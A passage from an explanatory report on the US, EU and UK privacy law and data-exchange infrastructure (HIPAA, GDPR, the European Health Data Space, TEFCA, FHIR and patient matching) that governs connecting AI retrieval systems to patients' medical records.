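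The change also affected ordinary hospitals. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* explains that many hospitals receive records from addiction programmes for treatment and care coordination, so every covered entity had to revise its privacy notice by the February deadline.

HIPAA defines psychotherapy notes narrowly, as a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, medicines, test results, treatment plans and summaries of progress don't count. The therapist who wrote the notes can use them for treatment, but almost everyone else needs the patient's authorisation, so a hospital should leave them out of a general index. A psychiatrist's ordinary progress note in the shared chart is not a psychotherapy note, however intimate it is, and HIPAA treats it like any other note.

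States can set stricter privacy rules than HIPAA, which overrides contrary state laws only where they protect privacy less. Several states have special rules for HIV, mental health or genetic information. California requires certain businesses that store medical information to be able to separate records of abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care, and to limit their disclosure outside the state. At the federal level, HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) restricted the use of PHI to investigate people over lawful reproductive care, but a federal court in Texas vacated much of the rule in June 2025. The court left in place the changes to privacy notices for addiction records, according to Groom Law Group's *Health Plan To Do List*.

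A real chart mixes all of these. The 2024 rule does not require a hospital to store Part 2 records separately once it has received them under a general consent, so a single index is lawful. But the ban on using these records in legal proceedings still applies, and a hospital can easily lose track of which text it covers. If a system retrieves the methadone clinic's letter and a doctor pastes the AI's summary into a new progress note, the note will contain the protected information without the letter's label. A filter that works by document type would miss it, both in later searches and when the hospital answers a subpoena.

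Excluding all sensitive records can harm the patient. Methadone can disturb the heart's rhythm and interacts with many common drugs. If the hospital keeps the methadone clinic's letter out of the index, the system may report a medicines list that looks complete but omits methadone. A hospital that excludes a category of records should tell users this next to the answer.

### When the patient sends the record to an app

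The second route starts with the patient's right of access. HIPAA entitles people to see or copy their medical and billing records, along with any other records the hospital uses to make decisions about them. Those other records may include an AI summary that a doctor relied on. The right does not cover psychotherapy notes. The patient doesn't have to give a reason, and the minimum-necessary rule does not apply.

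HHS amended these provisions in a rule published on 19 November 2026, which takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test* gives 19 July 2027 as the date by which covered entities must comply. Until then, a hospital has 30 days to answer a request, with one extension of up to 30 days.

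The new deadline for answering a patient's request for medical records is 15 calendar days. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that hospitals must answer sooner where practicable and can still take a single 30-day extension. According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, they must explain the delay in writing within the first 15 days. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Clock* warns compliance officers that asking the patient to clarify a request does not pause the deadline.

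The rule also defines a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic's examples are the apps in Medicare's library and those that request records for patients through TEFCA, the federal framework for nationwide exchange. Patients can have their electronic records sent to such an app if the hospital can produce them in the form the app needs. The hospital can't charge for this, or for viewing and downloading records through a portal.

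The new fee limits will probably save patients little. Gayed cites an HHS estimate of about $1.47 million a year across the whole country. OpenAI had also opened Health in ChatGPT to US adults four months before HHS published the rule, so patients could already connect their records. The rule gives them a firmer right to do this, but many hospitals' software already allowed it.

Identity checks may cause more trouble. A hospital has to establish who is asking, which record belongs to them, and whether they chose this app. HIPAA Path reports that CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and other groups warned HHS that these are separate tasks. Accounts of the final rule differ on how burdensome the checks can be. Gayed writes that a hospital may not use a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable, whereas HIPAA Path says it does not always have to choose the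 least burdensome method. Both say it can't put unreasonable obstacles in the patient's way. Separate federal rules on information blocking also limit a hospital's freedom to refuse requests for records.

HIPAA usually does not apply to the app's copy of the data. The app's maker is not a covered entity, and it is not a business associate because it works for the patient rather than the hospital. Under HHS guidance, the hospital is not responsible for what such an app later does with the data.

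The new rule distinguishes apps that serve the individual from products that act for a healthcare organisation, and Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that the same technology company may offer both. For example, when a hospital connects ChatGPT for Healthcare to its Epic records, OpenAI handles PHI for the hospital and needs a BAA. When a patient connects the same records to Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI is probably providing a personal health application.

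The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the main federal regulator once the data are in a consumer app. If an app's developer promises not to train models on connected records and then does so, the FTC can treat this as deception. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires makers of personal health records outside HIPAA to notify users and the FTC of a breach, which includes sharing data without the user's authorisation. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount company, for sharing users' health information with advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

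An app may be able to use a patient's record in ways a hospital cannot, if its terms allow those uses and it discloses them clearly. HIPAA lists what a hospital may do with a record and forbids the rest, while the FTC mostly holds companies to what they have promised.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what the service needs, and a separate signed authorisation to sell them. It also gives people the right to have their data deleted and to sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. California's medical privacy law treats some makers of health-record software as health care providers. The protection for a chart in an app can therefore depend on where the patient lives.

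### One question by both routes

Suppose a 58-year-old woman who takes methadone from an addiction clinic sees a cardiologist about palpitations. The cardiologist wants to know when she last had a heart scan, what it showed, and whether any of her medicines could be causing the palpitations.

The patient does not need to sign an authorisation if the cardiologist asks the hospital's own system, because the hospital holds the record and the purpose is treatment. The hospital must have a BAA with the company that runs the system, and that company must have agreements with its suppliers. The hospital's access policy must also allow a cardiologist to see these parts of the chart. If the patient consented to the clinic sharing her records for treatment, the clinic's letter can be in the chart and the system can use it. If she refused, the letter probably never arrived. In that case, the system's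 answer will omit methadone, the most likely cause, unless someone at the hospital has recorded it separately.

The system logs the question and the answer. The hospital can review the log to check the tool's quality without asking the patient. To publish a study based on the log, the hospital needs the patient's authorisation, a waiver or data that meet one of the other exceptions. The vendor can't use the log to improve its product for other customers unless she authorises it or someone first de-identifies the log under a business associate agreement (BAA) that allows this.

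The patient can also ask the question herself. She signs in to her hospital's portal from an app and approves the transfer of her records. The hospital currently has a formal limit of 30 days to respond to the request, although an automated connection will usually take far less time. The app may also hold records from other hospitals, so it could find a scan that the cardiologist's system can't access.

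HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy of the patient's chart, but consumer law now governs the copy in the app, including the methadone letter if the hospital sent it. Whether the app company can train a model on her records depends mainly on its terms and her state's law. If she shows the app's answer to the cardiologist, who adds it to her chart, the hospital's copy of that text becomes protected health information (PHI).

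### How much the law deters hospitals

For the cardiologist's question, HIPAA is a poor reason for not connecting the record. It has permitted the use of PHI for treatment for more than twenty years, and the permission applies whether a person or a program finds the passage. Stanford's and Duke's systems already rely on it. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, and federal enforcement has recently been light. Fisher (2026), in the health-law blog post *Record Access Remains an Issue*, writes that the pace of settlements has slowed significantly over the past year and a half. The settlement that prompted the post, announced on 27 August, concerned a patient's right to get records, so a hospital can also face enforcement for withholding them.

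HIPAA's permission to use records for treatment covers only part of the arrangement, but a hospital's lawyers have to approve all of it. They have to decide whether the index holds more patient data than necessary, what the vendor may do with logs, and how to handle an addiction record that someone has copied into an ordinary note. HIPAA fines can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision, and patients can sue under state law after a breach. Refusing carries little legal risk when the tool is optional. Emmert (2026), in *HIPAA Update*, lists AI and vendor oversight among the compliance problems that healthcare organisations faced early in the year.

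According to GAO, HHS justified the November amendments partly by acknowledging that its existing standards may limit or discourage care coordination. One amendment lets hospitals send PHI to social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate a person's care. Gayed calls the earlier position on such disclosures "genuinely ambiguous". Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that Paula Stannard, who directs the Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing. Hospitals have until July 2027 to comply, so nobody can yet check whether it does. Because the amendment on disclosures deals with outside agencies, it does little for a hospital that is unsure about an AI vendor.

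Legal uncertainty therefore explains the shortage of shared indexes and vendor-built tools more convincingly than it explains the shortage of systems that read one chart at a time. It also helps explain why so few published studies used patient records. A research team that builds a retrieval system to publish a paper can't rely on the treatment permission, so it needs authorisations, a waiver, a limited data set or de-identified notes.

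## Getting legal permission in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Hospitals in the European Union and the United Kingdom, like those in the US, can usually let a record-connected system read a patient's chart for that patient's care without a signed form. Permission is harder to get for other purposes, such as testing the system on old charts, building an index of past cases or improving a vendor's product.

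The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. HIPAA protects a record only while certain organisations hold it, but the GDPR covers nearly any organisation that handles information about an identifiable person. If a patient sends a chart to an app, the app company has to comply too. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and its courts enforce a separate duty to keep medical information confidential.

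### Two grounds for every use

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. When a hospital connects its health records to a vendor's AI system, the hospital is typically the controller and the vendor is a processor.

The hospital needs a lawful basis under Article 6, as for any personal data. Article 9 also bans organisations from using "special category" data, which include health data, unless one of its listed conditions applies. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) summarises these conditions as explicit consent or medical necessity. Those two cover most bedside uses, but Article 9 also has conditions for research and public health.

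| Use | Usual Article 6 basis | Usual Article 9 condition |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Public task for a public hospital; contract or legitimate interests for a private one | Health care, under a professional bound by secrecy |
| Checking the quality of care | Public task or legitimate interests | Management of health services |
| Research | Public task, legitimate interests or consent | Research under EU or national law, or explicit consent |
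| A vendor's own product | Legitimate interests or consent | Explicit consent, unless the work qualifies as research |

Consent is usually a poor legal basis for using patient records in care. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a patient who needs treatment is in a weak position to refuse. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, and the hospital could then not justify a search it still needs to make. The hospital therefore relies on the health care condition and tells patients what it does with their records.

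National laws can add conditions for health data, so the rules for research or a case index vary between countries. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets health care providers reuse the data they already hold for quality assurance, research and statistics. A hospital elsewhere wanting to copy HemaGuide, the German system that searches past tumour-board discussions, would have to check its own country's law first.

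When researchers do ask for consent, they often can't name every future project in advance. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines that address this problem. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, researchers can combine broad consent to an area of research with separate requests for consent as individual projects are defined.

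### Contracts, risk assessments and models abroad

When a vendor acts as the hospital's processor, the contract must limit it to the hospital's documented instructions. The vendor needs the hospital's permission to bring in subcontractors and, as under a US business associate agreement, must delete or return the data when the contract ends. If the vendor uses the hospital's prompts to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds under Articles 6 and 9.

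Before starting, the hospital must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if the project is likely to put people at high risk. The GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the hospital must consult its regulator before it begins. The assessment should cover the index and the logs as well as the language model. Guan and colleagues sort the privacy risks of medical RAG into storage, transmission, retrieval and generation, which would make a sensible outline.

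Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, it needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The restriction doesn't cover a cardiologist who reads an AI summary and then decides what to do, as long as the cardiologist's review is more than a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

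Automated screening raises a harder legal question than answering questions about a patient's chart. In a process like Stanford's hospice screening, staff can review the patients the software selects, but if nobody reviews the rest, the decision to exclude them is fully automated. No court has ruled on whether that would breach Article 22. A European hospital could reduce the risk by having staff check a sample of the rejected charts.

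Sending records to a model outside the EU requires a further legal ground. So does letting a vendor's staff outside the EU read logs stored in Europe, because remote access counts as a transfer. For transfers to the United States, the simplest route is to use a vendor certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A hospital can instead use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, after assessing whether the destination country's law would undermine them. Certification may become another option, as Malta's data protection regulator reports in *EDPB brings clarity to data processing for scientific research* (IDPC, 2026) that the EDPB has approved the first European data protection seal as a transfer tool.

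### Records without names

To pseudonymise a chart, a hospital replaces the name and other direct identifiers with a code and keeps the key separately. The chart remains personal data for the hospital, which can still look up the code. It is less certain whether the chart is personal data for a company that receives it without the key, and the leading case on this question concerns a failed bank.

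After Banco Popular collapsed in Spain, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had not told them that Deloitte would receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that this broke the duty to inform people, but the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

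On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains. It accepted that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, since that depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people. But the Court held that the SRB's duty to inform people had to be judged from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’*, a law firm's case note, makes the same point about the sender's duty. A hospital that sends coded charts to an outside company therefore still has to tell its patients who the recipient is.

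The EDPB applied this approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation, published on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In a comment reported by MLex, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, called this a move from an "absolute" approach to a "more relative" one. However, a law firm's summary, Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), warns that a contractual prohibition carries less weight, even if it binds both parties. A vendor's promise not to identify patients is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make their charts anonymous.

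Clinical notes have to stay detailed to be useful for retrieval, and those details can identify a patient even to a reader without the key linking pseudonyms to patients. A hospital should therefore normally treat pseudonymised notes, and an index built from them, as personal data regardless of who receives them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The EDPB and the EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would narrow the definition significantly, according to EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced national governments' negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment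 on pseudonymisation. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual, which comes close to writing the SRB ruling into the GDPR.

The Council's position matters more for training than for retrieval. White reports that it would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. The privacy group noyb calls the result "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). The Commission's proposal would also have weakened Article 22, but the digital rights group EDRi notes in *The Digital Omnibus* that governments dropped that part from their first compromise.

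None of these amendments is law. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament have paused because of a split in the largest group, the EPP. A hospital signing a contract now should work from the existing GDPR.

### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a set of common rules for sharing health records. It has been in force since March 2025, but most of its duties don't apply until 2029 or later. It works alongside the GDPR and has separate rules for primary and secondary use.

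**Primary use.** Patients will be able to see key parts of their electronic records immediately and free of charge, and check who has opened them. Clinicians will be able to retrieve those parts from other member states in a common format. The European Patients' Forum expects quicker, better-informed care and fewer unnecessary tests.

Patients can also hide all or part of their records from clinicians, who will not see that anything is hidden. Hospitals will therefore have to warn users that any search of shared records may be incomplete.

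**Secondary use.** Each country will have at least one health data access body to decide who may use records for research, policy and similar purposes. Suppose a company wants to test a retrieval system on 5,000 old charts from three hospitals:

1. The company finds the data in a public catalogue, which the hospitals must keep supplied with descriptions of their datasets.
2. It applies to the access body, stating its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. If anonymous data won't do, it has to explain why it needs pseudonymised charts.
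3. The access body checks the purpose. Article 53 allows research, including the training, testing and evaluation of AI systems. Article 54 prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set insurance or loan terms, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco.
4. The access body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. A permit names the data, the purpose and the end date.
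5. The hospitals supply the charts, normally within three months, leaving out patients who have opted out. The access body then has two months to make them available.
6. The company works on the charts in a secure processing environment, a controlled computing space. It can take out only anonymous results.

Even without extensions, the company could wait eight months after submitting a complete application. Guidance from TEHDAS2, a European project preparing for the EHDS, sets out how access bodies should check purposes and protect trade secrets, but it isn't binding.

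Under the regulation, patients' data is included in secondary use unless they opt out. They can do so at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits already granted, and countries may let public bodies override it for certain important purposes. Official explanations have not always been clear that the system is opt-out. In a flyer, Portugal's health IT agency, SPMS (2025), tells citizens that their data may be used "with their consent", then describes a right to object.

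| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | General application; deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the Commission to settle key technical rules |
| March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries and electronic prescriptions; permits for most kinds of data |
| March 2031 | Exchange of scans, laboratory results and discharge reports; permits for the remaining kinds, such as genomic data |
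| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the secondary-use network |

As of December 2026, nobody can get an EHDS permit yet, and the EU is still writing the technical rules and guidance. Some countries already have similar national systems. In Finland, Findata has granted permits for secondary use since 2020, so a Finnish hospital has a working procedure to follow.

### Where the EHDS would help

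The regulation changes little for a clinician who types or pastes patient details into a system, because the GDPR already governs that use and no records move between institutions.

The European Health Data Space should help most with live retrieval of one patient's chart. From 2029, a cardiologist treating a visitor from another member state could retrieve a summary that lists her medicines, but the report of her last heart scan might not be available until 2031. The hospital would still need a contract with its AI vendor and an impact assessment, because the right to retrieve the summary does not determine how the vendor may handle it.

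An EHDS permit is less useful for a standing index of the hospital's own charts. If the index is used to care for the patients whose charts it contains, the relevant legal ground is the GDPR's health care condition, not an EHDS permit. The permit would be useful to an outside company that needs charts to develop or test the index.

Searching for similar patients is the use that the text of the EHDS supports most clearly, because Article 53 expressly allows applicants to use other people's health data to improve care and treatment. It is also the hardest use to carry out under the EHDS, because a doctor at the bedside can't wait months for a permit or paste another patient's pseudonymised record into a prompt outside the secure environment, where the records have to stay. A hospital could use a permit to test whether similar cases improve the AI's answers, then look for another legal ground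 to run the search in daily care.

Retrieval has an advantage over training in the secure environment. A company can test its search software there, then take out the software and the anonymous scores and leave the charts behind. A model trained on the charts is harder to take out because it may have memorised parts of them.

### Confidentiality in the UK

A UK hospital needs the same two grounds under the UK GDPR. It must also satisfy the common-law duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions. Under this duty, a clinician can share confidential patient information only with the patient's consent, under a legal power or duty, or where the public interest outweighs the patient's privacy.

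Clinicians rely on implied consent to use patient records for direct care. A patient who accepts a referral to a cardiologist can reasonably expect the cardiologist to read the relevant parts of the chart. Implied consent should also cover software that finds those parts for the cardiologist, provided the hospital has told patients about it. However, implied consent satisfies only the duty of confidentiality. It is not explicit enough to count as consent under the UK GDPR, so the hospital still needs another legal basis, such as public task.

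Implied consent does not cover product testing. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind, an AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, even though the app was for direct care.

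An organisation can apply for support under **section 251** of the NHS Act 2006 if its project in England or Wales needs identifiable records for medical research or health service management and asking every patient for consent is impracticable. An independent Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews the application. The Health Research Authority decides on research, and the health secretary decides on other uses. Approval lifts the duty of confidentiality for the project, but the UK GDPR still applies. Section 251 is not designed for decisions about individual patients' care, so it would be better suited to studying similar-case retrieval than to using it in daily practice.

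Patients in England can register a national data opt-out, which stops the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning in most cases, including most projects with section 251 support. The opt-out does not apply to their own care or to properly anonymised data. A hospital can therefore still use a record-connected system to care for a patient who has opted out, but would normally have to leave out that patient's chart when testing the system under section 251.

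Trust in one supplier can affect how many patients opt out. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which the minister, James Frith, attributed to mistrust of Palantir, the US software company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. NHS England had admitted in July that its paperwork did not disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data on the platform (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). A hospital connecting an AI vendor could make the same mistake if its privacy notice describes the software but not the access given to the vendor's support staff.

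The **Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** makes research somewhat easier. It confirms that scientific research can be commercial and lets people consent to an area of research when researchers can't yet specify every purpose. It also loosens the rules on automated decisions, but keeps strict limits on those that use health data. The government can also set binding information standards under the Act for companies that supply IT to health and care services, which could make records easier to connect. The Act leaves the duty of confidentiality in place, so a hospital that needed section 251 support before will generally still need it.

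### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is a trained model rather than a retrieval system, but the objections to it would apply equally to a large index of past cases. *Foresight* (2022) describes the original version, which learned to predict patients' future conditions from their medical timelines. The researchers used records from two London NHS trusts and the MIMIC data from Boston.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a later, much larger version of the model on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports. The training took place inside NHS England's secure data environment. The data included general practitioner (GP) records, which the NHS had collected for pandemic planning and research.

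GP leaders objected that they had not known about this use. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning. It questioned whether the use was lawful, asked NHS England to stop processing the data and told it to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure that nobody used the data "beyond its scope". The two organisations objected that permission to use the records for Covid research did not cover training a general predictive model, but neither alleged a leak.

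NHS England replied that privacy was central to the project and that strict governance and controls kept the data secure. In June 2025, it agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. A secure environment can stop researchers from taking records out, but it doesn't establish that they had permission to use those records for this project.

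The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner the following month. It argued that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it decided to allow the processing, and that a line in a 2020 public register did not describe Foresight.

The latest detailed account also comes from medConfidential, which is one side of the dispute. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) states that the team has not submitted the project for approval since the pause, and that the investigation report appears to be unpublished. The researchers' 2026 preprint contains no results from the secure environment because they had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. medConfidential also writes that everyone involved, including the researchers and the regulator, accepts that the "de-identified" data are still personal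 data. If so, the label did not exempt the project from data protection law.

Each GP practice is the controller of its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so a hospital that wants to index them needs the practice's agreement or a legal power. In May 2026, as part of a contract dispute, the BMA urged practices not to uphold data-sharing agreements with outside organisations (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). The government plans a single patient record for which GPs would no longer be the controllers. The BMA wants GPs to keep that role, Pulse reports. The BMA (2026) also argued that hospital staff can already view GP records through existing systems.

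### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose a hospital wants a vendor's system to read the chart of a woman with palpitations, but first wants to test the system on 5,000 old charts. The vendor runs its model in the United States. The table uses England's rules for the UK because the opt-out differs elsewhere in the UK.

| Part of the request | EU | England |
|---|---|---|
| Read her chart for her care | Article 6 basis and Article 9 health care condition | The same grounds under the UK GDPR, plus implied consent for confidentiality |
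| Use an outside vendor | Processor contract and impact assessment | The same |
| Test on 5,000 old charts | Research or quality grounds, depending on national law; EHDS permits from 2029 | UK GDPR grounds, plus consent or section 251 support; neither set of rules applies if the charts are truly anonymous |
| Respect patients' refusals | GDPR right to object and any national opt-out; EHDS opt-out when permits begin | UK GDPR right to object; national data opt-out for most testing under section 251 |
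| Send data to the US | Certified vendor, or standard clauses and an assessment | UK extension to the EU-US framework, or UK transfer clauses and an assessment |
| Add records from elsewhere | National sharing rules now; summaries from other member states from 2029 | Agreement of the GP practice or other controller, or a legal power |

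## Bringing together one patient's records from several institutions

A US hospital can often fetch a patient's records from other institutions within seconds, over networks that handle almost a billion exchanges a month, but the result may be incomplete. The networks usually have to match patients by details such as name, birth date and address, and when matching fails, the reply may not show that anything is missing. The networks also rely on requesters to be honest about why they want a record. That trust is at issue in a lawsuit that Epic and several healthcare organisations filed in January 2026.

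Most retrieval research up to mid-2025 avoided these problems, since even the MIMIC records come from a single hospital. The systems at Stanford and Duke, however, show clinicians records from other institutions.

### The path of a request

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with palpitations had her last heart scan at a different hospital. To find the report, her cardiologist's software typically goes through six steps:

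1. **Identify the patient.** The software sends her name, birth date, sex and address, and often a telephone number. It can't send a national patient number, as software in England can, because Congress has barred HHS from spending money to adopt one since the late 1990s.
2. **Find the records.** The software checks an index of where patients have received care, or asks likely institutions directly. Each one compares her details with its own patient list.
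3. **State a purpose.** The request carries a code, in this case for treatment.
4. **Authenticate.** The requesting organisation proves its identity with a digital certificate and usually passes on the user's name and role.
5. **Receive the records.** The other hospital returns whole documents, such as a discharge summary, or separate FHIR items, such as one laboratory result.
6. **Reconcile them.** Software or staff remove duplicates and look for conflicts with the local chart.

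A hospital can run these steps when the cardiologist asks a question or in advance, such as the night before an appointment. Running them in advance makes the answer faster but can miss a result that arrives the next morning.

### How FHIR and OAuth work

FHIR divides a chart into "resources". A Condition is a diagnosis, an Observation is a measurement or test result, and a MedicationRequest is a prescription. Each has named fields, so a program can ask for exactly what it needs. This request asks for one patient's potassium results since the start of 2026:

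`Observation?patient=123&code=2823-3&date=ge2026-01-01`

The code 2823-3 comes from LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests and measurements. If a hospital stores the result under a local code that nobody has mapped to LOINC, the request will not return it.

OAuth is the sign-in method that lets an app use someone's account without seeing the password. The app sends the patient to the hospital's own sign-in page with a list of the data it wants. She signs in and approves the request. The hospital then gives the app a temporary code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app attaches the token to every FHIR request, and the hospital checks that it covers this patient and this type of data. Access tokens often expire within an hour, but many apps also receive a refresh token that gets them a new one without another sign-in. A connection can therefore stay open for months, even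 if the patient has forgotten about it.

Clinicians can sign in the same way, as they do with OpenAI's Epic plugin. Automated processes can use a version in which nobody signs in and the program proves its identity with a cryptographic key that the hospital has registered.

Having the patient sign in largely avoids the problem of identifying her, because her portal account is already tied to her chart. But a token normally gives access to the records of only one institution or health system. If she has been treated at four, she may have to sign in four times, and the app will not retrieve records from a hospital she has forgotten.

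### Regional exchanges, Carequality and TEFCA

Regional health information exchanges, such as CRISP in Maryland, connect the hospitals, clinics and laboratories in a state or metropolitan area. Some keep central copies of the records, and others pass requests to the institutions that hold them. Their coverage tends to weaken at the region's border, which is a problem for patients who live near the border or spend the winter elsewhere.

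Two national frameworks, Carequality and TEFCA, connect networks to each other through rules and contracts. Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress created TEFCA through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*, 2026). Companies called implementers "onboard" healthcare organisations, and the contracts bind both groups.

Under TEFCA, a hospital joins through a Qualified Health Information Network (QHIN), which forwards the hospital's requests to the other QHINs. HHS recognised the first five QHINs in December 2023, including networks run by Epic and Health Gorilla. The two companies are now on opposing sides of a court case.

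TEFCA permits exchange for six main purposes: treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, decisions on government benefits, and individual access services. Participants generally have to answer records requests made by patients or for treatment, as TEFCA defines it, but have more freedom to decline other requests. These purposes don't include research or building a vendor's product. A hospital can therefore use TEFCA to fill gaps in the chart of a patient it is treating, but not to build an index of similar cases for research.

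Individual access services let a patient search the participating networks through one app. She proves her identity once, typically with an official document and a photograph of her face, and the app then requests her records without a separate sign-in at each hospital. This gives her a practical way to use her HIPAA right of access. It also brings back the matching problem, because each hospital has to work out which chart is hers.

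The HIPAA Journal's *Epic Sues Health Information Exchange Network Alleging Improper Record Access* reports almost a billion exchanges a month across both frameworks. TEFCA's share has been small but is growing fast. HHS announced in February 2026 that TEFCA had exchanged nearly 500 million records in total, up from about 10 million in January 2025. These numbers measure traffic rather than how complete patients' records are, because one emergency visit can trigger requests to many institutions and produce several copies of the same document.

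### How often the match fails

Simple matching software requires certain fields to agree exactly. More flexible software gives each field a score based on how strongly agreement suggests that two records belong to the same person:

$$w = \log_2 \frac{m}{u}$$

Here $m$ is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to one person, and $u$ is the same probability when they belong to two different people. If birth dates agree in 97% of true pairs and in one of every 20,000 random pairs, agreement adds about 14 points. Agreement on sex adds only about one point, because half of all random pairs agree. The software also subtracts points for disagreements and accepts pairs whose total is above a threshold.

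A high threshold for matching records causes missed matches. If the patient has married, moved house and changed her telephone number, the hospital that holds her heart scan may not recognise her. A low threshold causes wrong matches, especially among people with common names. A hospital district in the Houston area once counted 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia, 231 of whom shared a birth date with another Maria Garcia.

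A wrong match can do more damage than a missed one because it adds false information and discloses a stranger's record. Citations offer little protection, because if the software has filed someone else's scan in a patient's record, the citation will link to a genuine report that supports the answer. A cardiologist will notice the error only by checking the name on the report. Hospitals therefore have good reason to set a high threshold for matching and accept more missed matches.

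Match rates vary widely. In 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research organisation, reported that hospitals may fail to link as many as one in five patients to all their records within the same facility, and that up to half of matches may fail when organisations exchange records. At Intermountain Healthcare, a health system based in Utah, the match rate with one exchange partner rose from about 10% to more than 95% after the two cleaned up their data and adjusted their matching rules. Both results predate TEFCA, so they are a poor guide to its current performance. Intermountain's experience suggests that a hospital can considerably improve a low match rate by measuring it and working with its exchange partner.

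Small error rates add up when a patient's history is spread over several institutions. **As an illustration, suppose a patient has records at three institutions, each of which matches her correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others.** The chance of assembling the full record is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. More than a quarter of such patients would have something missing. The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

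| Correct match at each institution | Full record from three | Full record from five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

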